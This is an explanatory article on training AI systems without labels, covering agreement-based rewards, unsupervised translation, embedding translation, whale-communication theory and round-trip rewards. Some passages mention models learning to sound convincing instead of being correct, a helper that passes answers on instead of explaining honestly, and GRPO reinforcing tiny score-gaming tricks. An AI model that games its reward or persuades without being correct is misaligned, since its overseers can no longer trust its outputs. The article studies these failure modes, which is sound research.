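# Training AI systems on tasks nobody can label: consistency-based and unsupervised objectives

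## Learning from agreement when nobody can supply the answers

Consistency-based training is a family of methods for improving an AI system on tasks where nobody can say which answers are right. Ordinary training compares a model's output with an answer from a person or an instrument. Consistency-based training compares the model's outputs with one another, or with the input that produced them, and rewards the model when they agree. Examples include machine translation without paired sentences, training a model on the majority vote of its own samples, and choosing a dataset's labels by how well they fit together. These methods share the weakness that a set of answers can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

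### Labels, rewards and the KL penalty

A label is a correct answer, or a judgement of an answer, that comes from outside the model. It could be the word "cat" attached to a photograph, or a teacher's tick against the better of two essays. Developers use labels to correct the model during training and to measure its accuracy during testing.

The systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This training needs no outside labels, because the text itself contains the next token. But the model learns to predict what people write, whether or not it is correct. If writers on a subject usually repeat a mistake, a base model will give that mistake a high probability.

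Developers often follow this stage with reinforcement learning. They call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each input. They sample complete outputs from it, called rollouts, give each one a numerical score, called the reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. If there is a label, the reward can be 1 when the final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. Without a label, developers need a proxy reward, which is a score that a program can compute in place of the quality nobody can measure. Agreement is one such proxy. A related method uses pseudo-labels, which are answers that a model produced and that training then treats as labels.

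A policy that chases a reward without restraint may drift into strange outputs that happen to score well. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the input, y the output, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The developer picks the number β. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π/π_ref). Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and with β at 0.1 the move costs the policy 0.037 of reward.

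The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, even if one is right and the other is wrong.

### Why labels run out

Sometimes nobody knows the answer. An open problem in mathematics has no answer key, and neither does an inscription in an undeciphered script.

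In other cases someone could find out whether an answer is right, but only with considerable effort. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that leading specialists had set in their own fields. A program can grade competition mathematics by comparing a short final answer with the key, but these problems required full proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A solution from the person who set the problem is of limited help, since a correct proof can differ from it at every line.

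Sometimes people can supply labels, but the labels are bad. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five human annotators to pick out the man's post from pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% of the time on the examples meant for training, which is little better than guessing. A language model with correct labels to learn from reached 80%, so relying on the annotators' labels would have held it back.

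OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows these shortages together. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of a model it had not released. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the manuscripts address 372 of the about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had posed to the model. The average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so the model can produce papers faster than referees can read them. Referees may also be unable to understand what they read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list but could not make sense of the paper. The colleague said he would have binned it if it had come to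 him as a journal editor.

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results in the release have a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. OpenAI warns that some of the others could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction on which the other two depended. All three came from a cluster without Lean proofs, as thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports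 that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even a Lean certificate is a limited label, because it guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The formal statement, translated from English into code, may not match the problem mathematicians had in mind, and Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed the match. They see little room for a mismatch in the headline result on the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition. For OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to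 mathematics does not add up*, although Hansen thinks that the code does capture a solution.

### Christiano's Klingon problem

In 2020, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their users intend), illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment. A developer has large bodies of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no text exists in both languages and nobody speaks both. The developer trains a language model on the combined text until it is fluent in each language. The problem is how to then train the model to translate between them.

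The model has probably learned much of what a translator needs. To predict Klingon well, it has to learn which words appear near each other, what tends to follow what, and which statements make sense in a given situation, and it has to learn the same things about English. If its internal representation of an English word for victory resembles that of a Klingon one, the model in a sense already contains the translation.

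But no document in the training mixture contains a Klingon sentence followed by its meaning in English, so training the model to predict text never rewards it for explaining Klingon. The standard way to add a new skill is to have people compare outputs and to reward the model according to their choices. A person who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations is better. They can at most say which sounds more convincing, and a model trained on this judgement learns to sound convincing.

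Christiano also considered debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Suppose one model claims that the word "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims that it means "minor success". A successful debate breaks the disagreement into smaller questions until the judge can settle one, but this disagreement does not break down that way. The evidence is a faint tendency across a great many sentences, and to read any one of them the debaters must first agree on what its other words mean. The model may also be unable to cite the evidence, much as a Spanish speaker cannot list the conversations from which they learned a word's meaning.

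He was also dissatisfied with the existing techniques for translation without paired text, though they impressed him. As far as he knew, they could not lead to a model that describes its own uncertainty or explains an expression with no equivalent ("a small animal, something like a frog, I think"). He saw no reason to suppose that they draw out everything the model has learned. They are also specific to translation, while the problem is wider. For example, a model may learn to make well-founded guesses about which business plans will make money, but its user can check them only by acting on them and seeing the results.

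His own suggestion, which he called a vague hope, was to train a second model, a helper, that explains Klingon phrases in English. A person uses the helper's explanations to predict the next word in a Klingon passage, and training improves the helper until the person predicts well. The person then uses the helper to judge proposed translations, and these judgements supply the reward for training a translator. The advantage is that Klingon text provides plentiful labels for training the helper, since each next word serves as one.

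Readers of the proposal immediately asked what would make the helper give correct explanations. Suppose the passage is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could output the next word itself, or it could describe the text as being about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, which is false but still leads to the right prediction. Christiano had said that the scheme depends on a good prior over helpers, meaning an advance weighting that favours models that explain honestly over models that only pass on the answer. He had also said that he had no credible way to build one. In the discussion he allowed that a crude prior might be enough for translation, something like "the helper should mostly just explain the meaning of terms".

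One commenter proposed a debate over whole dictionaries, so that the judge wouldn't have to settle an argument over a single word. Each side writes a complete English–Klingon dictionary, the judge draws a Klingon passage at random, and the dictionary that helps more in understanding it wins. Christiano replied that the natural test of "helps more" is whether the reader predicts the next word better, which leads back to the helper. He added that a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is still a mediocre translator. The same commenter also suggested having the model complete a prompt in which researchers have analysed a Klingon phrase and "concluded it roughly means". The reply was that a good text predictor would at best reproduce what human researchers would conclude, and the aim was to find what they would miss.

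Another reply proposed a method closer to those in use today. It starts with an English text whose opening already has a Klingon translation. The translator translates the rest and is penalised according to how improbable the result is, under a fluent model of Klingon, as a continuation of the translated opening. The commenter expected this to lead to good translations, even from a translator that began with gibberish. But the score depends only on the Klingon text, so a translator could ignore the English and write whatever Klingon was most predictable. The training objective therefore also has to tie the output to the input. The simplest way is to translate the Klingon back into English and compare the result with the original.

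### Consistency without correctness

A round trip penalises a translator that ignores its input, but it does not guarantee a correct translation. For example, say the Klingon for "red" is "rok" and the Klingon for "blue" is "bel" (both words are invented here). The correct translator turns "red" into "rok" and "rok" back into "red". A second translator swaps the colours in both directions, turning "red" into "bel" and back, and "blue" into "rok" and back. It makes no round-trip errors, because "the red door" and every other sentence return unchanged, yet it translates Klingon text about red things into English text about blue things.

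This case generalises. If f is the correct translation and σ is any rearrangement of English words, a translator that applies σ and then f on the way out, and the inverse of f and then the inverse of σ on the way back, always recovers the original. Ten colour words have 3,628,800 rearrangements, all of which pass every round trip, but only one gives the correct translation.

Using round trips alone ignores other evidence, such as how often each word occurs. The counts in this table are made up, but real counts might follow a similar pattern.

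| Occurrences per million words | English | Klingon |
|---|---|---|
| red / rok | 200 | 195 |
| blue / bel | 190 | 205 |
| red / rok, directly before "blood" | 50 | 48 |
| blue / bel, directly before "blood" | 2 | 3 |

Matching by frequency gets this wrong. Red is the more common colour word in English and bel is the more common one in Klingon, so the crossed translator fits slightly better. Two texts on different subjects often differ by this much, and for words of similar frequency the comparison is close to noise.

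Context is much better evidence of which translator is correct. In Klingon, when one of the two colour words stands before "blood", it is rok 48 times out of 51. The correct translator renders "red" as rok in 50 cases of "red blood" and "blue" as bel in 2 cases of "blue blood"; the crossed one swaps rok and bel. A model of Klingon with these frequencies gives the correct set of translations a log-probability that is higher by 48 × ln 16, or about 133, an overwhelming difference. The crossed translator still passes all its round trips, but it usually puts bel before "blood", which Klingon text rarely does.

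This evidence depends on the translator already having "blood" right and on the two peoples writing about similar worlds. A translator that also swaps "blood" and "sky" would turn "red blood" into "blue sky", and only further context (skies have clouds, blood has a smell) would reveal the error. If Klingon blood were blue, the same calculation would pick the wrong translator with the same confidence.

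People can also be consistent and wrong. When Wen and colleagues asked annotators which of two blog posts was more likely to be the man's, the annotators never contradicted themselves by choosing both, but they were right on 60% of the test examples.

### What has to be added to agreement

Agreement rules out some possible answers, but identifying the true one among the rest requires something else. There are a few ways to supply it.

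It may come from a prior that already favours the right answer. The KL penalty is one way such a prior acts, because it keeps the odds between outputs with equal reward where the reference model put them. If the base model gave the correct translation ten times the probability of the crossed one, training on a reward that scores them equally leaves that ratio unchanged. The penalty also preserves an error when the base model favours the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues built a case in which the model has no useful prior. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, took pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as the better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. Their coherence method did no better than random guessing, because language models don't associate mentioning the sun with quality in a poem.

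Constraints can also rule out wrong labels, provided they break the particular symmetry that lets those labels through. If the only aim is that each label should be easy to predict from the others, marking every claim "true" succeeds. Wen and colleagues prevent this with simple rules of logic, for instance that two different answers to one mathematical question cannot both be true. This rule can also expose a labelling in which every label is reversed. If three rival answers are labelled true, false, false, reversing the labels makes two answers true, which breaks the rule. Their rule for comparisons is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both hold. Reversing every label doesn't break this rule, because each pair still has one winner, although it is the wrong one. Only the model's prior sense of what "better" means can then favour the right labelling over the reversed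 one.

Agreement between judges is evidence about the answer when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the second judge merely repeats the first, they are right 80% of the time, no better than one judge alone. If the judges are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, they are right in just 31% of the cases where they agree. Agreement is more reliable on questions with many possible answers. If the judges are still right 40% of the time but their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, they are right in 82% of the cases where they agree, because they seldom make the same mistake.

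Independence is hard to get in practice. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew were consistent with one another because two of them built on a construction that the same sign error had spoiled. Samples from one model share its training, and models from different companies share much of their training text. Disagreement is easier to interpret, since at least one side must be wrong, but it doesn't show which. When the mathematician in Information Age asked ChatGPT about the October papers, it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination", which means that either the paper or ChatGPT is wrong.

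### Choosing a signal

If a task can be checked mechanically, as when Lean verifies a proof of a statement that someone has read carefully, training should use that check before any form of agreement. Otherwise, the choice of method depends on the structure of the task.

| What the task offers | Signal to use | A wrong result that also scores well |
|---|---|---|
| A mapping that a model can reverse, such as translation | Map the output back and compare it with the input | A swap or private code that both directions share |
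| Short answers that a program can compare, such as a final number | Sample many answers and reward the most common | A mistake that the model makes more often than it gets the answer right |
| Many claims with logical relations between them | Choose labels that predict one another and break no rule | One label for everything, or a coherent labelling of some other concept |
| Several models with different training | Reward answers that the models confirm for each other | An error that all of them learned from the same sources |

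Some tasks admit more than one signal, and combining signals helps when they fail in different ways. Voting suits the final number in a calculation but not a mathematical proof, because two correct proofs need not share a line. The statement of a theorem suits a round trip, in which one model writes it in Lean and another translates the Lean back into English. Comparing the result with the original would expose many accidental mismatches, but it would miss a definition that both models misread in the same way. Using a second model with different training gives some protection against that. None of these signals can show whether someone prefers poems about the sun. Only that person can supply the answer, so a few labels from them are more useful than any amount of agreement.

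## Translating between two languages without paired examples

In late 2017 two research groups trained translation systems on ordinary text in two languages, without any sentences paired with their translations. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) and *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) both covered English, French and German. In both procedures the system translates a sentence and then learns to recover the original from its own translation. This round trip alone would let through errors such as the red–blue swap, so both groups began by working out a rough dictionary from the contexts in which words appear.

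### A dictionary from word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers (300 in most of these experiments) that a program computes from the words that tend to occur near a given word. "Cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors lie close together. The program computes the English vectors from English text and the French ones from French text, so the individual numbers can't be compared across languages, but the distances between words may correspond. If "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "parliament", then "chat" probably lies near "chien" and far from "parlement". If the two sets of vectors have the same shape, some rotation lines them up, and the French word nearest to an English word is its translation.

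In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues looked for this rotation without known word pairs. A matrix W moves each English vector x to a new position Wx. A network called the discriminator receives vectors and guesses whether each is a moved English vector or a French one. Training alternates between improving these guesses and adjusting W to make them less accurate. When the discriminator does no better than chance, the clouds overlap. The researchers kept W close to an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the English cloud without changing the distances inside it.

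This first alignment is only roughly right. To improve it, Conneau and colleagues picked out pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours and treated them as a dictionary, which makes them pseudo-labels. Let the columns of X be the English vectors in these pairs and the columns of Y their supposed translations. The best orthogonal matrix is the one that minimises

‖WX − Y‖

and it has an exact solution, W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ (a standard way of factoring a matrix). A few wrong pairs do little harm if the correct ones outweigh them.

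Another difficulty is that some words, called hubs, lie close to a great many others and so turn up as the translation of far too many words. Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with the score

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.70 to the English word and a rarer French word has 0.68. If r is 0.60 for the English word, 0.65 for the hub and 0.50 for the rarer word, the hub scores 0.15 and the rarer word 0.26, so the method picks the rarer word.

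On 1,500 test words from English to Spanish, the discriminator's alignment alone found a correct translation 69.8% of the time. The refinement raised this to 79.1%, and the hub correction raised it to 81.7%. Starting from a ready-made dictionary of 5,000 words gave 81.4%, so the dictionary didn't help for Spanish. It did help for more distant languages, raising accuracy from 44.0% to 51.7% for Russian and from 32.5% to 42.7% for Chinese.

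### From a dictionary to a translator

A dictionary can only translate word by word, which leaves the words in the wrong order. Lample and colleagues therefore trained a network with an encoder, which turns a sentence into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder, which turns the vectors into a sentence. Both languages use the same encoder and decoder, but each has its own table of word vectors. Training minimises the sum of three equally weighted losses.

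The repair loss involves one language at a time:

L_repair = E[Δ(d(e(C(x))), x)]

C damages the sentence x by dropping each word with a probability of 10% and shuffling the rest by at most three places. The encoder e reads the damaged version, the decoder d writes a sentence in the same language, and Δ measures how little probability the decoder gave to the words of the original. To recover the original, the network has to learn the language's word order and which words are likely to be missing. Without the damage, it could get a perfect score by copying one word after another, and would do equally well on a string of random words.

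The back-translation loss connects the languages:

L_back = E[Δ(d(e(C(M(x)))), x)]

M is the translation system from the previous round, and it stays fixed during the current one. M translates a sentence x into the other language, C damages the translation, and the network is trained to recover x. This prevents the decoder from producing fluent sentences unrelated to its input. The input in each training pair is machine-made and often poor, but the target is a sentence that a person wrote, so the network learns to produce human-like sentences. The loss applies in both directions.

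The last loss uses a discriminator again, this time on the encoder's output:

L_adv = −E[log p_D(wrong language | e(x))]

The discriminator estimates which language a sentence came from, and the encoder's loss falls as the discriminator puts more probability on the wrong language. This keeps the encoder from storing English and French in separate regions. Otherwise, a decoder that had learned to write French from encoded French would get unfamiliar input when translating from English.

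Artetxe and colleagues used no discriminator. Their system has one encoder for both languages and a decoder for each, and it keeps the aligned word vectors in the encoder frozen. It damages sentences by swapping neighbouring words, and it back-translates each small batch with the current model instead of waiting for the next round. Their dictionary also relied on a little outside information, since its alignment began from numerals that the two languages share. They argue that back-translation alone would fail because an untrained model's first translations are gibberish. The network would learn to ignore them and write whatever is common in the target language. One of the replies to Christiano's Klingon problem has the same loophole.

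### One caption through one round

Lample and colleagues show successive translations of a French photo caption, "une photo d'une rue bondée en ville". The dictionary alone translates it as "a photo a street crowded in city". Training then drops and reorders words, which might produce "photo a a crowded street city". The network learns to translate English into French by recovering the original caption from this damaged English. It learns the opposite direction from English captions that the dictionary has translated into broken French.

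After the first round, the network translates the caption as "a picture of a street crowded in a city". It has added "of" and the "a" before "city", which the dictionary left out but English captions usually contain. This network becomes M for the next round, so the next set of training inputs has fewer errors. The second round gives "a picture of a crowded city street" and the third "a picture of a crowded street in a city".

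### The published scores

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. They calculate the share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the human version. They then take the geometric mean of the four shares, lower it if the output is too short, and multiply by 100. The human translation of the caption is "a view of a crowded city street". Counting the full stop as a word, the second round's output has 7 of its 8 words in common with the human version, 5 of its 7 pairs, 4 of its 6 triples and 3 of its 5 four-word sequences, for a BLEU of 70.7. The third round's output is just as good a translation, but it has no four-word sequence in common with the human version, so it scores 0. Researchers therefore calculate BLEU over a whole test set, and even then small differences in score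 mean little.

These are the scores from 2017, next to those of the same networks trained on paired sentences.

| System and test | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues, captions, English to French | 32.8 | 56.8 |
| Lample and colleagues, news, English to French | 15.1 | 28.0 |
| Lample and colleagues, news, German to English | 13.3 | 25.6 |
| Artetxe and colleagues, news, English to French | 15.1 | 19.9 |
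| Artetxe and colleagues, news, German to English | 10.2 | 15.0 |

Ordinary translation was already better than the right-hand column suggests. Google's system of the time scored 38.95 from English to French on the news test that Artetxe and colleagues used. Lample and colleagues estimate that their 15 million unpaired sentences in each language were about as useful as 100,000 paired ones.

They also removed parts of their system to see which mattered, scoring its French-to-English caption translations after one round. The complete system scored 28.1. The score fell to 22.7 without the discriminator, to 20.0 without the repair loss and to 16.9 when the sentences were not damaged. The dictionary enters the system through the aligned word vectors and the first back-translations, and the system needs only one of these to get started. It scored 27.1 without the first back-translations, 26.1 without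 the aligned vectors and 9.2 without either.

Back-translation made a bigger difference in the news experiments of Artetxe and colleagues. From French to English, their system scored 7.3 with sentence repair alone, below the 10.0 of word-by-word translation, and 15.6 with back-translation added. It still got some details wrong. In one sentence it kept "April 2008" but turned "octobre" into "May" and 1,073 deaths into 1,064. Different months appear in similar contexts, as do different numbers, so context gives little evidence about which is which.

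Scores rose quickly over the next few years. In *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018) reported a score of 28.1 for translating English to French. In *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2019) reported 22.5 for English to German on a 2014 test, half a point higher than the winner of the 2014 competition, which had used paired data.

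Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, replaced the word-vector dictionary with GPT-3, a large language model. They had GPT-3 translate a small set of sentences without examples, then used those translations as examples in its prompt to generate many more. They trained a model on the resulting translations and improved it with back-translation, reaching a BLEU score of 42.1 from English to French.

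All these numbers are now out of date. For widely written languages, a user can ask a general-purpose language model for a translation. But such a model was probably trained on many translated pages, so its skill is weak evidence of what a system can learn from unpaired text. The same doubt applies to the older systems. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) acknowledges that its training text could contain human translations and that its evaluation still depends on a human-made test set.

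### Distant languages and mismatched texts

English, French and German are similar languages, and the experiments used similar kinds of text in each language. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested how much these similarities mattered by running the method of Conneau and colleagues on other languages. Translating from English, it found the right word 81.9% of the time for Spanish, 45.1% for Hungarian and 32.7% for Turkish. For Finnish, Greek and Estonian, it was right less than 0.1% of the time. A much larger Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words didn't help. The method did work between Estonian and Finnish, which resemble each other, and was right 29.6% of the time.

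Translation failed even between English and Spanish under less favourable conditions. Accuracy was close to zero when the English and Spanish vectors came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, and zero when the researchers computed the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm. The clouds of points then no longer had the same shape.

A very weak label fixed much of this. When Søgaard and colleagues started the alignment from words spelled identically in both languages, accuracy rose from 0 to 31.5% for Estonian, and reached 28.0% for Finnish and 43.0% for Greek. They also found that a measure of similarity between the two clouds predicts accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.89 across eight language pairs. However, they calculated it from words whose translations they already knew, which limits its usefulness.

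Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, tested whole translation systems that started from a language model trained on both languages, rather than from a word-vector dictionary. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

| From | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| German | 23.8 | 39.5 |
| Russian | 12.0 | 29.1 |
| Chinese | 1.5 | 26.2 |
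| Kazakh | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| Gujarati | 0.6 | 9.9 |

Training without paired sentences was meant to help languages like Kazakh and Gujarati, which have few of them. For German, training on 50,000 paired sentences, supplemented with back-translation, worked better than training on 100 million unpaired sentences in each language. For Russian, 20,000 paired sentences were enough to do better. Kim and colleagues advise against using the unpaired method for any product if even a small paired collection exists.

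Similarity between the unpaired texts in the two languages matters more than their quantity. With one million German and English sentences, the system came within about 2 BLEU points of its score with 100 million. Changing the German side from news to political documents, while keeping the English side as news, cut the German-to-English score from 23.3 to 11.5. The same change cut the Russian score from 11.9 to 2.3. The mismatch was subtler for Chinese. The system scored 15.1 from English into Chinese with 1.7 million sentences of Chinese web news from 2008 to 2018, but 1.9 with 28.6 million sentences of agency news from 1995 to 2008.

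Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, isolated the effect of subject matter using United Nations documents that exist in several languages. Training on paired French and English documents gave a BLEU of 29.9. Hiding the pairing lowered the score only to 27.6, and using French and English halves with no documents in common gave 27.0. When they combined the French documents with English web pages, the score fell to 3.9. Web pages in both languages gave 22.4, so the use of web pages alone does not explain the drop. Sinhala and Nepali, which are distant from English, use different scripts and had poor-quality training text, scored 0.2 and 0.4. Marchisio and colleagues report that the first good results for those two languages came from training one model on many languages before teaching it to translate.

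### Why a bad start doesn't correct itself

Distant languages, mismatched texts and incompatible vectors all cause failures by spoiling the initial alignment, because back-translation then trains the system on the resulting mistakes. Suppose the initial system translates the German "vier" (four) as "eight". Back-translation produces English sentences containing "eight" and trains the system to translate "eight" back into "vier". This improves the round trip while reinforcing the error. Kim and colleagues found this error in their German system. In another of their examples, the translation of a Russian sentence about a new mother's identity left several words in Russian and added an unrelated reference to a dolphin.

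When they pretrained the initial model on only 10,000 sentences, no amount of translation training produced a reasonable system. With 20 million pretraining sentences, 100,000 sentences of translation training were enough to reach a BLEU of 20. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, report that a dictionary that improves itself must also start above a minimum accuracy, which the initial alignment doesn't reach for pairs such as English and Japanese. Their remedy changes the number of dimensions in the word vectors. Søgaard and colleagues had already found that using 40 dimensions instead of 300 raised accuracy for Finnish from almost nothing to 15.3%, but lowered it for Spanish to 50.3%.

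Near the threshold, training can succeed or fail by chance. Marchisio and colleagues built the dictionary for the French documents and English web pages ten times. In five runs, less than 0.1% of the entries were correct, and in the other five, more than 15% were. The run that scored 3.9 BLEU had a dictionary accuracy of 0.0%. A later run got 17.1% of the entries right and scored 17.4 BLEU. Repeating only the alignment step on the same word vectors changed little, so the outcome depended on chance variation in the vectors.

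Anyone who knows a few words of both languages can catch such a failure early. If 17% of a dictionary is correct, the chance that it gets 20 randomly chosen test words all wrong is 0.83²⁰, or about 2%. Twenty known words are enough to reject most failed runs before the most compute-intensive part of training, but a developer who knows none can't make this check.

Lample and colleagues selected a version of their system without labels by translating sentences there and back, calculating BLEU against the originals, and keeping the version with the best score. Within one training run, this score had a 0.95 correlation with true translation quality. Between runs with different settings, the correlation was 0.75, and choosing with 500 real pairs sometimes gave a system 1 or 2 points better. But these figures come from language pairs where the method works, and a small experiment by Kim and colleagues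 shows how the score can mislead. One "language" consisted of lower-case letters and the other of the same letters in capitals, so the right translation was to change the case. A network can also reproduce every sentence by copying it unchanged in both directions. When the two alphabets started with unrelated vectors, the network learned to change the case in only 2 of 10 runs. All ten runs reached a reconstruction loss of zero, so the loss could not be used to distinguish the two successes from the eight failures. When matching letters started with equal vectors, all ten runs succeeded.

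Full-sized systems also copy their input, which explains the leftover Russian words. One remedy is to restrict the output vocabulary to the target language. Another is to remove the signal that identifies the input language to the encoder. This change raised one Russian-to-English system's score from 4.3 to 11.9 BLEU.

### Translating between embedding models

The same idea has since worked on text embeddings. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Each model arranges its vectors differently, so one model's vectors can't be used in place of another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one model's vectors into another's without seeing any text encoded by both models. Each model has its own adapter, and a shared network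 maps the adapters' outputs into a common space.

To test vec2vec, researchers translated a text's vector from one model and checked whether the nearest vector in the second model belonged to the same text. It did in 99% of cases for one pair of models and 95% for another. An alternative method uses optimal transport, which looks for the way to move one set of vectors onto the other with the least total movement. It scored 0% on both pairs, yet on the second pair its vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones, against 0.87 for vec2vec. A translated vector can evidently be similar to the correct one and still be closer to the vectors of thousands of wrong texts, so average similarity is a poor test of a translation.

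In 2018, changing the algorithm was enough to ruin the alignment of English and Spanish words. vec2vec can connect separately built models, which suggests that they arrange texts in much more similar ways, at least when they process the same language. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) returns to linear transformations, which Conneau and colleagues used for words. Neither result helps with a language whose speakers write about different subjects.

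### How much text a whale translator would need

Whale communication is an extreme case of that problem, since nobody can assume that whales and people talk about related subjects or structure their messages similarly. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether translation could still be possible. Several of them belong to Project CETI, which studies sperm whales. Their framework assumes a fixed family of possible translators, one of which is right, and a prior, such as a language model of English, that distinguishes plausible translations from implausible ones. The right translator should turn whale messages into plausible English, while a wrong one should eventually produce nonsense.

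The logic is a matter of counting. Suppose there are K possible translators, and each wrong translation of a message has an independent probability α of being recognisable nonsense. A translator that gets a share ε of messages wrong then survives m messages with a probability of at most exp(−αεm). The chance that any such translator survives is below δ once

m ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (αε)

Ten words can be matched one-to-one with ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, each of which is a possible translator. If half of all wrong translations are nonsense, about 394 messages are enough to rule out, with 99% confidence, every translator that gets more than a tenth of messages wrong. For a thousand words, the number of possible translators has 2,568 digits, but the number of messages needed rises only to about 118,000, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of translators.

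This also explains why a more complex language may be easier to translate. The messages have to differ from one another, since repeating a message tests nothing new. An animal that uses ten calls one at a time has only ten messages, far short of 394. If it combines the calls in threes, it has 1,000 messages but still only ten calls to translate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove bounds of this general kind for two simplified models of language and confirm them on synthetic data. They conclude that it may be feasible to translate animal communication that is complex enough.

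The weak point is the assumption that wrong translations produce nonsense. A translator that confuses October with May produces sensible English nearly every time. If only one wrong translation in a thousand is recognisable as wrong, the ten-word example needs about 197,000 messages instead of 394. The prior could also be wrong about whales and rule out a correct translation because no person would ever write it. The formula gives the number of messages needed but no method for finding the right translator among the candidates, which is the step where the systems for Finnish and Gujarati failed.

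Researchers can test such methods on invented languages before trying them on animal communication. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies the codes that artificial agents develop among themselves, for instance in games where one agent describes an object so that another can pick it out. Researchers can check a translation against the object the agent was describing, which they can't do with whale recordings.

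## Rewarding a language model when its output can be turned back into the input

The translation systems of 2017 used round trips to make training pairs, with the machine's translation as the input and the original sentence as the target. Developers who start from a capable language model can instead use the round trip as a reward. The model produces several outputs, a reverse model turns each one back into an input, and training favours the outputs whose reconstructions are closest to the original input. The method needs only a way to score the match, so it also suits tasks such as describing a program or captioning a picture.

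Researchers call a task and its reverse "dual tasks", and they call using one to train the other "dual learning". *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a machine translation method that He and colleagues introduced in 2016.

### The recipe and its settings

For each input x, the policy samples a group of outputs. The reverse model maps each output y to one or more reconstructions x̂, and a similarity function s compares them with x:

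R(x, y) = average of s(x, x̂) over the reconstructions made from y

A common way to update the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each output against the others in its group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four translations score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, their values of A are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first more probable and the last two less probable. Because A is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, small differences in score can produce large values of A. If the scores are 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, the first output's A is 1.73, so training can reinforce a trick that gains a hundredth of a point as strongly as a real improvement.

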